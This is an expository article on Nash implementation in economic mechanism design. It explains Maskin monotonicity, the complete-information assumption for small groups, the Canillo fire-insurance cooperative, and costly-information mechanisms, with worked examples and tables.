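# Nash implementation under complete information: Maskin monotonicity, no veto power and the case for small groups

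## What it means to implement a rule in Nash equilibrium

Nash implementation is a problem in economic theory about a designer who knows what ought to happen in every possible situation but does not know which situation has arisen. The people concerned know, but they have their own interests, so she cannot rely on their word. Instead, she writes the rules of a game for them to play. The theory establishes when some set of rules will lead self-interested players to the outcomes she would have picked with full knowledge, and to no others. It assumes that they will play a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone.

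Nash implementation is part of mechanism design, which Maskin (2009) describes in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, as the "engineering" side of economics. The theorist starts from a goal and looks for an institution that would reach it. The designer may be a government that must decide how much to spend on roads without knowing how much citizens value them, or an auctioneer who wants an asset to go to whoever values it most. The participants may also be the designers. When a home buyer and a builder write a contract, they design the mechanism themselves, and a court only enforces it.

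### The parts of the problem

Maskin's lecture contains an example small enough to carry all the definitions. An energy authority must choose one source of energy for a society of two consumers, Alice and Bob. They are the *agents*. The *outcomes* are the things the authority could choose: gas, oil, coal or nuclear power. A *state* is a full description of every agent's preferences over the outcomes, and here there are two. In state 1 the consumers care mostly about the present, in state 2 mostly about the future. Alice wants convenience and Bob wants safety, so their rankings differ from each other and shift between the states:

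| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Worst | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority knows this whole table but not which half of it is true. Designers in this theory always know the list of possible states, and the only thing they don't know is which one holds. Their task is easier when the list is shorter, as Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) point out in *Implementation Theory*.

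A *social choice rule* lists the desirable outcomes in each state. If it lists exactly one outcome in every state, it is a *social choice function*. The authority wants a source that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, so its rule is a function. A more tolerant authority might accept any outcome unless some other outcome is better for everybody. That rule lists gas, oil and nuclear power in both states. It excludes coal because both consumers prefer oil to coal in state 1 and gas to coal in state 2.

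A *mechanism* consists of a set of messages for each agent and a function that turns the messages sent into an outcome. The messages need not be statements about anything; a bid, a vote or a choice between two buttons will do. The agents send them once, at the same time, and the designer must stick to the function she announced. Maskin's mechanism for the authority gives each consumer two messages:

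| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

A *Nash equilibrium* in a given state is a list of messages, one for each agent, such that no agent can get an outcome he prefers by changing only his own message. In symbols, write g for the function that turns messages into outcomes and uᵢ(a, θ) for agent i's payoff from outcome a in state θ. The messages m = (m₁, …, mₙ) form a Nash equilibrium in state θ if

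uᵢ(g(m), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ), θ) for every agent i and every message mᵢ′ open to him,

where m₋ᵢ stands for the messages of everyone else. In state 1 Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Given Left, Alice prefers Top, which brings oil, to Bottom, which brings nuclear power. So (Top, Left) is the only equilibrium, and the outcome is oil. In state 2 Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and given Bottom, Bob prefers gas to nuclear power. The only equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), and the outcome is gas. The authority gets what it wanted in both states without ever learning which one it was in.

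The calculation relied on Alice knowing Bob's ranking, since in state 1 she plays Top only because she expects him to play Left. It assumes *complete information*, meaning that the state is common knowledge among the agents. Each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on, while the designer does not know it and no court could establish it. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) gives the example of a house renovation, where the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but an outsider could not verify it. Serrano thinks the assumption is especially justified for small groups like this, a claim that needs separate examination.

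### Every equilibrium, or just one

Let F be the social choice rule, F(θ) the set of outcomes it recommends in state θ, and NE(θ) the set of Nash equilibria of the mechanism in that state. The mechanism implements F in Nash equilibrium if

g(NE(θ)) = F(θ) for every state θ.

A mechanism implements a rule in Nash equilibrium if, in every possible state, its set of equilibrium outcomes equals the set of outcomes the rule recommends. Theorists call this *full* implementation. In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, Maskin (1999) splits this condition into two requirements, that every recommended outcome can arise as an equilibrium and that every equilibrium leads to a recommended outcome.

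In the energy example, the two-by-two mechanism satisfies both halves for the authority's own rule. For the tolerant rule, which lists gas, oil and nuclear power in each state, the mechanism never leads to an unacceptable outcome, but no equilibrium produces nuclear power, which is on the list. Maskin and Sjostrom call this *weak* implementation. They do not treat it separately because a mechanism that weakly implements a rule fully implements a narrower one, in this case the authority's.

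*Partial* implementation relaxes the requirement much further. The mechanism must have, in each state, some equilibrium with a recommended outcome, but it may also have other equilibria with outcomes that are not recommended. (Serrano uses "partial" for the weak notion above.) Much of the work on auctions, regulation and contracts requires only partial implementation, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, one can build a *direct* mechanism, in which agents report what they know, where honest reporting is an equilibrium and produces the same outcomes. A theorist looking for the best achievable outcome can therefore consider only direct mechanisms.

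The principle does not address what other equilibria those mechanisms might have. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, gives examples. In some auctions of a divisible good, the bidders have an equilibrium in which they share the good at a very low price, with each bidding aggressively for anything less than his expected share to deter the others. The economist Paul Klemperer has argued that this sort of implicit collusion plagued real auctions, including Britain's electricity market. Elections have the same weakness. If voters all believe that a candidate has no chance, nobody wastes a vote on that candidate, who then loses.

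### Why the designer cannot just ask

If the agents all know the state, the obvious mechanism is to ask them what it is. Whether that works depends on what the designer does when the answers disagree.

Suppose the energy authority tosses a coin between oil and gas whenever Alice and Bob name different states. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore tosses the coin every time and chooses the right fuel half the time.

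A harsher response to disagreement does make honesty an equilibrium. Suppose there is a fifth outcome, a blackout, which both consumers rank last in both states, and the authority imposes it whenever their reports differ. If the state is 2 and Bob says so, Alice does best to say so too. But the same threat can also make lying an equilibrium. If the state is 2 and Bob says "state 1", Alice can agree and get oil or contradict him and get a blackout. She will agree, even though she ranks oil last among the four energy sources in state 2. Serrano makes the general point that when any disagreement triggers a universally bad outcome, every unanimous announcement is an equilibrium, true or false. In every state, the equilibrium outcomes therefore include everything the rule would recommend in any state.

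With three or more agents, the designer can drop the threat and ignore a lone dissenter. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium because, as Maskin and Sjostrom note, nobody can change the outcome by deviating alone. Every unanimous lie is an equilibrium for the same reason. This construction works for any social choice function, so under complete information with at least three agents, partial implementation rules nothing out. The only restriction on what can be implemented comes from requiring that there be no bad equilibria.

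One might still hope that people would settle on the truth because it is the obvious thing to say. Serrano grants that honesty has this kind of pull, but he also gives an example, in a footnote, where the pull runs the other way. There are two agents, two states t and t′, and three outcomes a, b and c. The rule recommends a in state t and b in state t′. Both agents have the same preferences. In state t, a is worth 1 to each and b is worth 2; in state t′ it is the reverse; c is always worth 0. The mechanism asks both for the state, follows the rule if they agree and imposes c if they do not. When the true state is t, the payoffs are:

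| | Agent 2 reports t | Agent 2 reports t′ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 reports t | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 reports t′ | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Truth-telling is an equilibrium, since an agent who deviates alone drops from 1 to 0. The joint lie is also an equilibrium, since an agent who deviates alone drops from 2 to 0, and both agents prefer it to truth-telling. State t′ is the mirror image. Maskin (2011) discusses a game with the same structure in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* and treats the equilibrium that is better for everyone as the one players would naturally gravitate to. On that view, the designer here should expect to be deceived.

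The example proves slightly less than it seems to, because its rule is strange. The rule picks the outcome both agents like less in each state, and no mechanism could implement it. Any mechanism that did would have to produce a for some pair of messages, since the rule picks a in state t. But in state t′ both agents like a best, so neither would gain by changing their message, and a is an equilibrium outcome where the rule calls for b.

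In the energy example, the rule is sensible, but the blackout mechanism fails because of the question the authority asks. The two-by-two mechanism succeeds because it handles differently the case where the agents act in state 2 as if it were state 1. In that mechanism, they would do so by playing (Top, Left). Alice can then switch to Bottom and get nuclear power, which is her favourite outcome in state 2. She could make the same switch in state 1, but nuclear power is her worst outcome there, so she has no reason to. The mechanism therefore gives an agent a deviation that she gains from only when the agents are misrepresenting the state. Maskin monotonicity is, roughly, the condition that a rule leaves room for such a deviation.

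### Why Nash equilibrium, and how the theory arose

A designer would much rather give each agent a *dominant strategy*, a message that is best for him whatever the others send, than rely on Nash equilibrium. An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to know or guess anything about the others. Majority voting between two candidates gives each voter a dominant strategy, because his ballot changes the result only when the other votes are tied, and then he does best to vote for the candidate he prefers.

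With three or more candidates, honest voting is generally not a dominant strategy for everyone. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that if chance plays no part, only a trivial game can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences. Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same conclusion for voting in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is usually stated for social choice functions that can select at least three outcomes, where agents may rank the outcomes in any strict order. If honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone under such a function, the function is dictatorial: one agent always gets his favourite among the outcomes it can select. There are exceptions under narrower assumptions about preferences. When money enters everyone's payoff additively, the taxes devised by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore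 Groves make honesty dominant and the public decision efficient, but the money collected and paid out generally does not balance.

Economists responded by weakening the requirement. Nash equilibrium requires only that each agent's message be a best response to the messages the others actually send, and Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, attribute the more encouraging results to this weakening. However, agents must now forecast one another's messages correctly, which is why the theory assumes complete information.

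The formal framework grew out of a debate over central planning. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that planning could match the performance of markets, and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it. Maskin describes Leonid Hurwicz as fascinated by the debate and frustrated that nobody had defined terms such as "decentralization". In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a fixed rule for converting them into outcomes. In 1972 he introduced incentive compatibility and proved that, in an ordinary exchange economy, no mechanism can together make honesty a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and always reach an efficient allocation.

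Maskin met this work in a course that Kenneth Arrow taught at Harvard. As he recalls in *Eric S. Maskin*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, he then spent most of a postdoctoral year in Cambridge trying to work out which rules a designer could implement, until he saw that monotonicity was the key. Others were finding particular mechanisms at about the same time. In 1977, Groves and John Ledyard published a mechanism for economies with public goods whose Nash equilibria are all efficient. Maskin wrote up his more general result that year as a working paper at MIT. People in the field read it in that form, so he saw little point in publishing it, and it didn't appear in the *Review of Economic Studies* until 1999. His original proof that the conditions suffice had a gap, which Steven Williams, Rafael Repullo and Tatsuyoshi Saijo closed in the 1980s.

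### The order of a designer's work

A designer who wants to implement a rule should first check whether the agents know one another's preferences. If they don't, Nash equilibrium is the wrong prediction. If they do, she lists the states that could arise, because a rule that can't be implemented when any preferences are possible may be implementable when only a few are. She then tests the rule for Maskin monotonicity on that list. If the rule fails, no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium.

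With three or more agents, the designer checks whether a monotonic rule also satisfies *no veto power*, which requires the rule to recommend any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank top. If it does, Maskin's theorem guarantees that some mechanism implements the rule, and the proof shows how to build one. If it does not, the rule may still be implementable, but the designer needs a finer test to find out. With only two agents, the rule must meet extra conditions, because when the two reports conflict the designer cannot tell from them who lied.

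If a rule fails the monotonicity test, the designer must choose what to give up. She can change the rule, shorten the list of states if she has good grounds to, settle for getting the right outcome with probability close to one, or let the agents move in turn and rely on a more demanding notion of equilibrium. However she arrives at a mechanism, she then has to ask whether real people playing by its rules would reach the equilibrium.

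## Whether the agents know enough about one another

A designer who relies on Nash equilibrium must first ask whether the agents know one another's preferences. Serrano gives two reasons for assuming that they do. The first is that complete information is the "first step of analysis", a simpler case to settle before supposing that the agents, like the designer, don't know one another's preferences. The second is that the assumption can be realistic. He writes that it is "especially justified" when the problem concerns "a small number of agents that hold good information about one another". The first reason is uncontroversial, but the second is open to dispute because it joins two conditions, few agents and good information, and one often holds without the other.

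### The owner and the contractor

In Serrano's house renovation example, the owner and the contractor both know which days the plumber didn't come, but a judge hearing the case a year later has only their conflicting accounts. The mechanism is the contract the owner and contractor wrote.

A court can enforce a contract about facts it cannot establish, because the contract need not mention those facts. The contract can list the notices that each party may send by a given date and specify the result of each combination. The court then has to establish only who sent what. Corchón (2007), in *The Theory of Implementation*, interprets a mechanism similarly, with the messages as contracts among the agents and the outcome function as the legal system that turns those contracts into allocations. He explains that agents need a mechanism because a state consists of preferences and productive abilities,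 which are hard to describe and easy to manipulate. If they could write the state itself into an enforceable contract, they could list the right outcome for every state and punish whoever failed to comply.

In Serrano's example, the things that no outsider could verify include the number of telephone calls the contractor made in search of a plumber. The owner would not know that number either, unless she was present when he made the calls. The number is therefore the contractor's private information, and the assumption of complete information fails for it.

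Even if both parties know what happened, a mechanism can respond to it only if it changes someone's preferences. Suppose the contract is meant to refund the owner 200 for each day the plumber missed, and both parties care only about money. Then she wants the largest refund and he wants the smallest, however many days the plumber missed. Their preferences are the same in every state, so any mechanism gives them the same game with the same equilibria, and the refund cannot depend on the absences. Serrano proves that any rule implementable in Nash equilibrium must be *ordinal*, meaning that if it recommends different outcomes in two states, some agent must rank some pair of outcomes differently in them. The plumber's absences may change preferences in this way. For example, an owner who has gone three weeks without water may now prefer a quick finish in plain tile to the marble she ordered,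 and the contractor will know this because she has told him.

### Shared knowledge and proof

A fact is *mutual* knowledge when every agent knows it. Complete information also requires common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows that every agent knows the fact, and so on without end. How many of these levels the agents use depends on the mechanism.

In the energy authority's two-by-two mechanism, one consumer has a dominant strategy in each state, and the other needs to know only that consumer's ranking. Neither has to consider what the other believes about his or her beliefs. Such beliefs can matter when a mechanism rewards two agents for giving the same answer. Neither agent then has a message that is best whatever the other sends, and each wants to send the message he or she expects from the other. Even a doubt many levels up, about what one agent believes the other believes and so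 on, can change what both do.

The agents need a mechanism because no court could establish the state. If one could, they could write the state into the contract. But the court's inability to establish the state does not help the agents predict one another's behavior. The requirement that the agents know the state also conflicts with the requirement that a court cannot establish it. The more people know a fact, the easier it usually is to prove, because a court can call witnesses who have no stake in the matter. This is perhaps a better argument for small groups than familiarity. Two people alone in a house can easily share a fact that neither can prove, but a hundred people seldom can, unless the fact is something like a preference, which is hard to prove no matter who knows it.

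### How the burden grows

If each agent's preferences can vary independently of everyone else's, each of n agents must learn the rankings of the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) separate items of knowledge. Common knowledge adds further layers. In the next layer, each agent must know that each other agent knows every ranking but his own, which makes n(n − 1)² items.

| Agents | Rankings the agents must know of one another | Items at the next layer |
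|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 980,100 |

Maskin and Sjostrom concede that a mechanism in which everyone reports the complete state sends the designer an enormous amount of information, which takes money and time, but they add that much less can suffice. Tatsuyoshi Saijo showed that each agent need report only his own preferences and those of one neighbour, with the agents arranged in a circle. For a hundred agents, that is 200 rankings instead of 10,000. This shortens the reports but does little to reduce what the agents must know, because they must still all name the same recommended outcome, and which outcomes the rule recommends can depend on everyone's preferences.

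The count is right only for independent preferences, and those in the energy example are not independent. Alice's ranking in state 1 differs from her ranking in state 2, so she can infer the state, and therefore Bob's ranking, from her own preferences. Bob can do the same, and each knows that the other can. With a hundred consumers, half with Alice's rankings and half with Bob's, the state would still be common knowledge, because one shared circumstance changes everybody's preferences together. But if Alice may care about the present or the future regardless of which Bob cares about, there are four states, and she can infer nothing about his ranking from her own, even though there are only two people.

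So the members of a large group may know enough about one another when a pair does not. Buyers and sellers often lack this knowledge. In the standard model of a sale between two people, as Corchón sets it out, each has a private valuation of the good. He also mentions the owner of a defective car, who may hesitate to reveal its condition if sound cars sell for more. By contrast, the two women who brought their quarrel over a baby to King Solomon both knew who the mother was, though he did not. They had the knowledge the theory requires, but it is still not enough for Solomon's purposes, as the test for monotonicity shows.

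Sometimes it is enough for a few members of the group to know the state. Serrano gives an example with four people who each hold a dollar. Two of them always know which of three states holds, while the other two cannot tell two of the states apart. If a lone dissenting report leaves everyone with nothing, honest reporting is an equilibrium for any rule. But no rule that divides the money differently in different states is fully implementable, since there is always another equilibrium in which everyone reports the same state whatever the true one is. The same would happen if all four knew the state, because they all want more money in every state and so nobody has a reason to expose the false reports.

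Small groups also have drawbacks. With two agents, a rule must satisfy stronger conditions to be implementable, and the agents can renegotiate an outcome that neither of them likes. People who know one another well also tend to care about one another, which makes their preferences different from those the designer assumed.

Maskin and Sjostrom are more guarded than Serrano. They allow that complete information "may be reasonable" in some cases, but say that in others it makes more sense to let agents attach probabilities to many states. They take Maskin's theorem and the work that followed it as working out the logical implications of complete information. That reading depends on discounting the possibility that people who do not know one another's payoffs might still reach a Nash equilibrium. Hurwicz had hoped in 1972 that they would. He did not want to assume complete information, so he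 pictured each agent revising his message by a fixed rule until nobody wanted to change.

Agents may not need to know one another's payoffs to reach a Nash equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom cite experiments published by Smith in 1979, in which people played the same game repeatedly. Groups whose members did not know one another's payoffs appeared more likely to end at a Nash equilibrium of the single game than groups whose members did. Maskin and Sjostrom suggest that even trying to manipulate an opponent may be too hard when one does not know the opponent's payoffs. But these players could learn from repeated play, whereas the owner and the contractor renovate the house only once.

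### The farmers of Canillo

Serrano's survey mentions a cooperative of farmers in Andorra whose fire insurance, he says, Nash-implements an almost efficient allocation. Although the farmers live in a mountain parish where everybody knows everybody, *La Crema* (Cabrales, Calvó-Armengol and Jackson 2003) found that the insurance works well when the group is large, because each household then has little to gain from misreporting the value of its property.

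Farmers from the 102 farms in the parish of Canillo set up the fire insurance cooperative in 1882 on the initiative of the local priest. Once a year every farmer attends a meeting and announces a value for each of his buildings. If a building burns down, he receives the value he announced, and all the members, including him, pay in proportion to their own announcements. Nobody appraises the buildings, and the cooperative's officers check only that the building burned, so a family can insure it for what it is worth to them, including sentimental value, and not just for its market price.

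Household i announces mᵢ, the announcements sum to M, and wealth is assumed to consist of the property that may burn. If only i's property burns, i ends up with mᵢ(M − mᵢ)/M. If only household j's burns, i pays mᵢmⱼ/M. Announcing more therefore raises a household's payment after its own fire, but also its contributions after other people's. If everyone is honest, the owner of the poorest farm has more left after his own fire than after a rich neighbour's, because his own fire destroys little. Being averse to risk, he would like to even this out, which he can do by announcing a bit less than the truth. The richest farmer gains by announcing a bit more. Cabrales and colleagues prove that honesty is an exact equilibrium only if all the properties have the same value.

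With two households of unequal wealth, the scheme fails because either both stay out or the richer one announces the largest sum the rules allow. Adding members solves this problem. Cabrales and colleagues worked through a case in which half the households own property worth 10,000 and half own property worth 30,000, and each property has a one in a hundred chance of burning. Utility is the square root of wealth, so a poorer household without insurance has an expected utility of 99.000. The table shows how this household fares when all the others are honest.

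| Households | Its utility if honest | Its best announcement | Utility it gains by that announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.370 | 6,000 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 99.452 | 7,992 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 99.500 | 9,925 | 0.00001 |

With two households, shading the truth is worth about an eighth of what honest insurance brings. With four it is worth about a sixtieth, and with a hundred next to nothing. As the cooperative's total wealth grows, announcements in every equilibrium in which anyone takes part approach the truth, and the outcome approaches efficiency. (There is always one further equilibrium, in which everybody announces zero and nobody has insurance, so the mechanism does not quite implement anything in the full sense.)

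The near-efficiency therefore comes from having many members, although four are enough to achieve much of it. It does not depend on members knowing one another's affairs, since the results hold when property values are private, provided each household believes that it is a small part of the total. Familiarity matters in Canillo for a different reason. An owner who could insure a barn for more than it was worth might be tempted to burn it, and neighbours who would have to pay have good reason to watch him. The cooperative's records list only 21 fires between 1884 and 1950.

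### When the agents must pay to learn the state

In all these cases, whatever the agents know has cost them nothing. Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, drop that assumption. A planner wants to convict a defendant if he is guilty and acquit him if he is not. She asks two investigators, each of whom can find out the truth at a cost c, and neither she nor the other investigator can see whether he bothered. She cannot check the verdict afterwards, so the payments can depend only on what the investigators say. They care about their pay and their costs, and not about the verdict. The obvious mechanism rewards agreement:

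| | Investigator 2: innocent | Investigator 2: guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator 1: innocent | acquit; each gets R | convict with probability ½; each gets 0 |
| Investigator 1: guilty | convict with probability ½; each gets 0 | convict; each gets R |

Suppose the defendant is guilty with probability ¼, the inquiry costs 10, and R is 100. If the other investigator does his job honestly, an investigator who does the same gets 100 − 10 = 90. If he instead says "innocent" without looking, he gets 100 three times in four, or 75 on average. So honest work is an equilibrium here, as it is for any R of at least 40.

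It is also fragile. Suppose the possible circumstances are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and circumstance t has probability η(1 − η)ᵗ, where η is tiny. In circumstance 0 the first investigator is the defendant's friend and wants an acquittal more than almost anything else. In all the others both investigators are unbiased. The first investigator can recognise circumstance 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. The second cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on.

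In circumstance 0, the friend says "innocent" whatever the truth. When the second investigator knows only that the circumstance is 0 or 1, he gives 0 a probability of 1/(2 − η), slightly more than half. So even if the defendant is guilty, he thinks his colleague is more likely than not to say "innocent". He is paid only for agreeing, so he says "innocent" too and saves the cost of the inquiry. When the first investigator knows that the circumstance is 1 or 2, he knows that he is not the friend. But he thinks it slightly more likely than not that his colleague knows only that the circumstance is 0 or 1 and will say "innocent", so he does the same. The same reasoning applies in every later circumstance. In the only equilibrium, both investigators always say "innocent" and the defendant always goes free. This happens even if η is 0.01, when both investigators are unbiased 99 per cent of the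 time.

The gap between mutual and common knowledge causes the problem here. In circumstance 2, both investigators know that neither is biased, but the first suspects that the second suspects him of bias. In circumstance 100, the doubt appears only after about a hundred levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs, yet it still determines the verdict.

Pei and Strulovici repair the mechanism by treating the two verdicts differently. The planner convicts only if both investigators say "guilty", and she pays more for agreeing on "guilty" (R²) than for agreeing on "innocent" (R¹), with nothing for disagreement. (The superscripts are labels, not powers.) With a cost of 10 and a guilty defendant one time in four, R² must exceed R¹ by at least 80, so let R¹ be 100 and R² be 200. An investigator then stops reporting truthfully only if he thinks the chance that his colleague will say "innocent" regardless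 is above 53 per cent. For the doubt to spread from one circumstance to the next, the next must be less than 0.875 times as likely as the one before. Probabilities that shrink this fast add up to at most eight times the chance of the original bias. In the series above, each circumstance is 0.99 times as likely as the one before, so the doubt does not spread. If the biased investigator instead wants a conviction, he cannot bring one about alone. When the defendant is innocent and his colleague is honest, saying "guilty" leaves the verdict unchanged and loses him his reward.

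One weak point remains. An investigator who wants a conviction and who would find an inquiry very expensive might say "guilty" without looking, and others might follow him. Pei and Strulovici give such a person something else to say. They add a second message for guilt, written "−guilty", which has the same effect on the verdict but a different reward, R⁰:

| | −guilty | innocent | guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
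| −guilty | convict; R⁰ each | acquit; R⁰ each | convict; 0 each |
| innocent | acquit; R⁰ each | acquit; R¹ each | acquit; 0 each |
| guilty | convict; 0 each | acquit; 0 each | convict; R² each |

With R⁰ at 70, a biased investigator who says "guilty" blindly gets at most ¼ × 200 = 50, as long as his colleague says "guilty" only when the suspect is guilty. Saying "−guilty" gets him at least ¾ × 70 = 52.5, so he prefers it. Unbiased investigators have no reason to copy him, since agreeing on the truth pays more.

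Mechanisms of this sort also work outside the courtroom. Pei and Strulovici prove that such mechanisms can approximate any social choice function when biases and unusual costs are rare, provided one state is more likely beforehand than any other. If there are more than two agents, the designer can pick two and ignore the rest. Pei and Strulovici also show that no finite mechanism works for every possible bias if biases are common.

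They secure only partial implementation. If each investigator expects the other to say "guilty" without looking, each does best by saying it too, and the planner convicts everybody. In the numerical example this pays each of them 200, while honest work pays ¼ × 200 + ¾ × 100 − 10 = 115. Under the first mechanism the payoffs were closer, at 100 and 90. The repair protects honest work against rare biases, but it also makes the lazy equilibrium more tempting.

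No other table removes that equilibrium. If the colleague's message does not depend on the truth, an investigator who learns the truth gains only a chance to steer the verdict, and these investigators do not care about the verdict. Pei and Strulovici prove that, whenever agents' preferences over outcomes do not depend on the state and learning the state is costly, every finite mechanism has an equilibrium in which nobody learns it. The same holds for agents whose preferences do depend on the state if the cost is high enough relative to what is at stake for them. Full implementation is possible again if at least one agent's preferences vary with the state in the way the rule requires and his cost of learning it is low. The planner can then offer that agent a menu of outcomes, each with its own payment, and ignore the other agent.

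### Judging a real case

Before relying on complete information, a designer can put these questions to the case in front of her:

1. Which facts are in dispute, and whose ranking of the outcomes do they change? If they change nobody's, no mechanism will make the outcome follow them.
2. Could a court establish those facts at a reasonable cost? If so, the parties should write them into the contract and forget about mechanisms.
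3. Does each agent's own ranking give away everyone else's? If it does, the size of the group hardly matters. If preferences vary independently, she should go through the n(n − 1) items and ask of each how that agent would have found out.
4. Did the agents learn the state together? People who watched the pipe burst in the same kitchen know that the others know. People who each heard about it in private may not, and for them a mechanism in which somebody has a dominant message is safer than one that pays for agreement.
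5. Did anyone have to pay for the knowledge? Then she should look for the equilibrium in which nobody pays, and work out how much the agents would earn in it.
6. Might one of them have a friendship or a grudge that the others cannot see, and how sure are the others that he has not?
7. If the agents do not know enough, is each of them a small part of the whole? A simple rule like Canillo's may then come close to the right outcome without the knowledge. If not, she needs the theory of incomplete information, in which agents act on probabilities.

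## Testing a rule for Maskin monotonicity

Once a designer is satisfied that the agents know the state, she can check whether the rule she wants to implement is Maskin monotonic. Suppose the rule recommends outcome a in one state, and in a second state no agent prefers any outcome to a that he did not already prefer to a in the first. A Maskin monotonic rule must then recommend a in the second state too.

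### The condition

An agent's *lower contour set* at a is the set of outcomes he likes no better than a in a given state, including a itself:

Lᵢ(a, θ) = {b : uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ)}.

A social choice rule F is *Maskin monotonic* if, for every outcome a and every two states θ and θ′,

a ∈ F(θ) and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i together imply a ∈ F(θ′).

A Maskin monotonic rule that chooses a must keep choosing it through many changes in preferences. Agents can reorder the outcomes they rank below a, or those they rank above it, without changing their lower contour sets at a. They can also become indifferent between a and an outcome they used to consider worse. But if one outcome overtakes a in even one agent's ranking, the condition no longer requires the rule to choose a.

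For testing, it is easier to turn the definition round. If F recommends a in state θ but not in state θ′, then there must be an agent i and an outcome b such that

uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) and uᵢ(b, θ′) > uᵢ(a, θ′).

This is a *preference reversal*, and it has a direction. The agent must turn against the outcome that the rule drops.

### Why every implementable rule satisfies it

The proof uses one more set. Fix a list of messages m. Agent i's *attainable set* contains every outcome that he can bring about by changing only his own message:

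Aᵢ(m) = {g(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ) : mᵢ′ is any message open to i}.

In the energy authority's two-by-two mechanism, Alice's attainable set at (Top, Left) is oil and nuclear power, and Bob's is oil and coal. An agent has no reason to deviate from m exactly when he prefers nothing in his attainable set to g(m). So m is a Nash equilibrium in state θ if and only if Aᵢ(m) ⊆ Lᵢ(g(m), θ) for every agent i. The lower contour sets change with the state, but the attainable sets don't, because the designer fixed the mechanism without knowing the state.

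Now suppose that some mechanism implements F. Maskin and Sjostrom give the proof in a few lines:

1. Let F recommend a in state θ. Full implementation requires every recommended outcome to arise in equilibrium, so there is an equilibrium m in state θ with g(m) = a.
2. Since m is an equilibrium in θ, Aᵢ(m) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ) for every agent i.
3. Let θ′ be a state in which a has fallen behind nothing, so that Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every i.
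4. Together, these give Aᵢ(m) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every i. So m is an equilibrium in θ′ as well, and its outcome is still a.
5. Full implementation also requires every equilibrium outcome to be a recommended one. So F recommends a in θ′, which is what monotonicity demands.

Step 5 does not hold under partial implementation, so partial implementation escapes the restriction. The proof applies to any mechanism, whatever the number of agents or the kind of messages they send, but it assumes that the agents do not randomise. If outcome a arose only when they chose their messages at random, each would be comparing lotteries, and an agent's ranking of outcomes does not determine his ranking of lotteries over them. With that proviso the theorem has stood since 1977, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey that compares Western mechanism design with its Russian counterpart,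 still states it in one line.

Maskin illustrates the argument in his lecture with a variant of the energy example. Bob's ranking is the same in both states: nuclear power, oil, coal, gas. Alice's top two are gas and then oil in both states, but she ranks coal above nuclear power in state 1 and below it in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Any mechanism that implements this rule must have a pair of messages that is an equilibrium in state 1 and produces oil. Bob has no more reason to abandon his message in state 2 than in state 1. Alice would abandon hers only to get gas, the one outcome she prefers to oil, but she would have done that in state 1 too. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in state 2, so the consumers can end up with oil when the authority wants nuclear power.

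### Running the test

The designer works through the list of possible states as follows.

1. Take an ordered pair of states, θ and θ′, and find every outcome that the rule recommends in θ and drops in θ′.
2. For each such outcome a, go through the agents in turn. Write out the agent's lower contour set at a in θ and in θ′, and look for an outcome that is in the first set and missing from the second.
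3. If some agent has one, record his name and the outcome, and move on. If no agent has one, stop, because the rule fails.
4. Repeat for every ordered pair. Going from θ′ to θ is a separate test from going from θ to θ′.

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* calls the agent in step 3 a "whistle-blower" or "test agent" and the outcome a "test allocation", in the version of the condition that *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) gives for social choice functions. The original energy rule, oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, passes:

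| Outcome the rule drops | Agent | Lower contour set before | Lower contour set after | Test outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, from state 1 to state 2 | Alice | oil, coal, nuclear | oil | coal, nuclear |
| | Bob | oil, coal, gas | all four | none |
| Gas, from state 2 to state 1 | Alice | gas, coal, oil | all four | none |
| | Bob | gas, coal, nuclear | gas | coal, nuclear |

The record is worth keeping because it can be used to build a mechanism. The two-by-two mechanism uses one test outcome in each direction, and both times it is nuclear power. Alice can get it by leaving (Top, Left) in state 2, and Bob can get it by leaving (Bottom, Right) in state 1.

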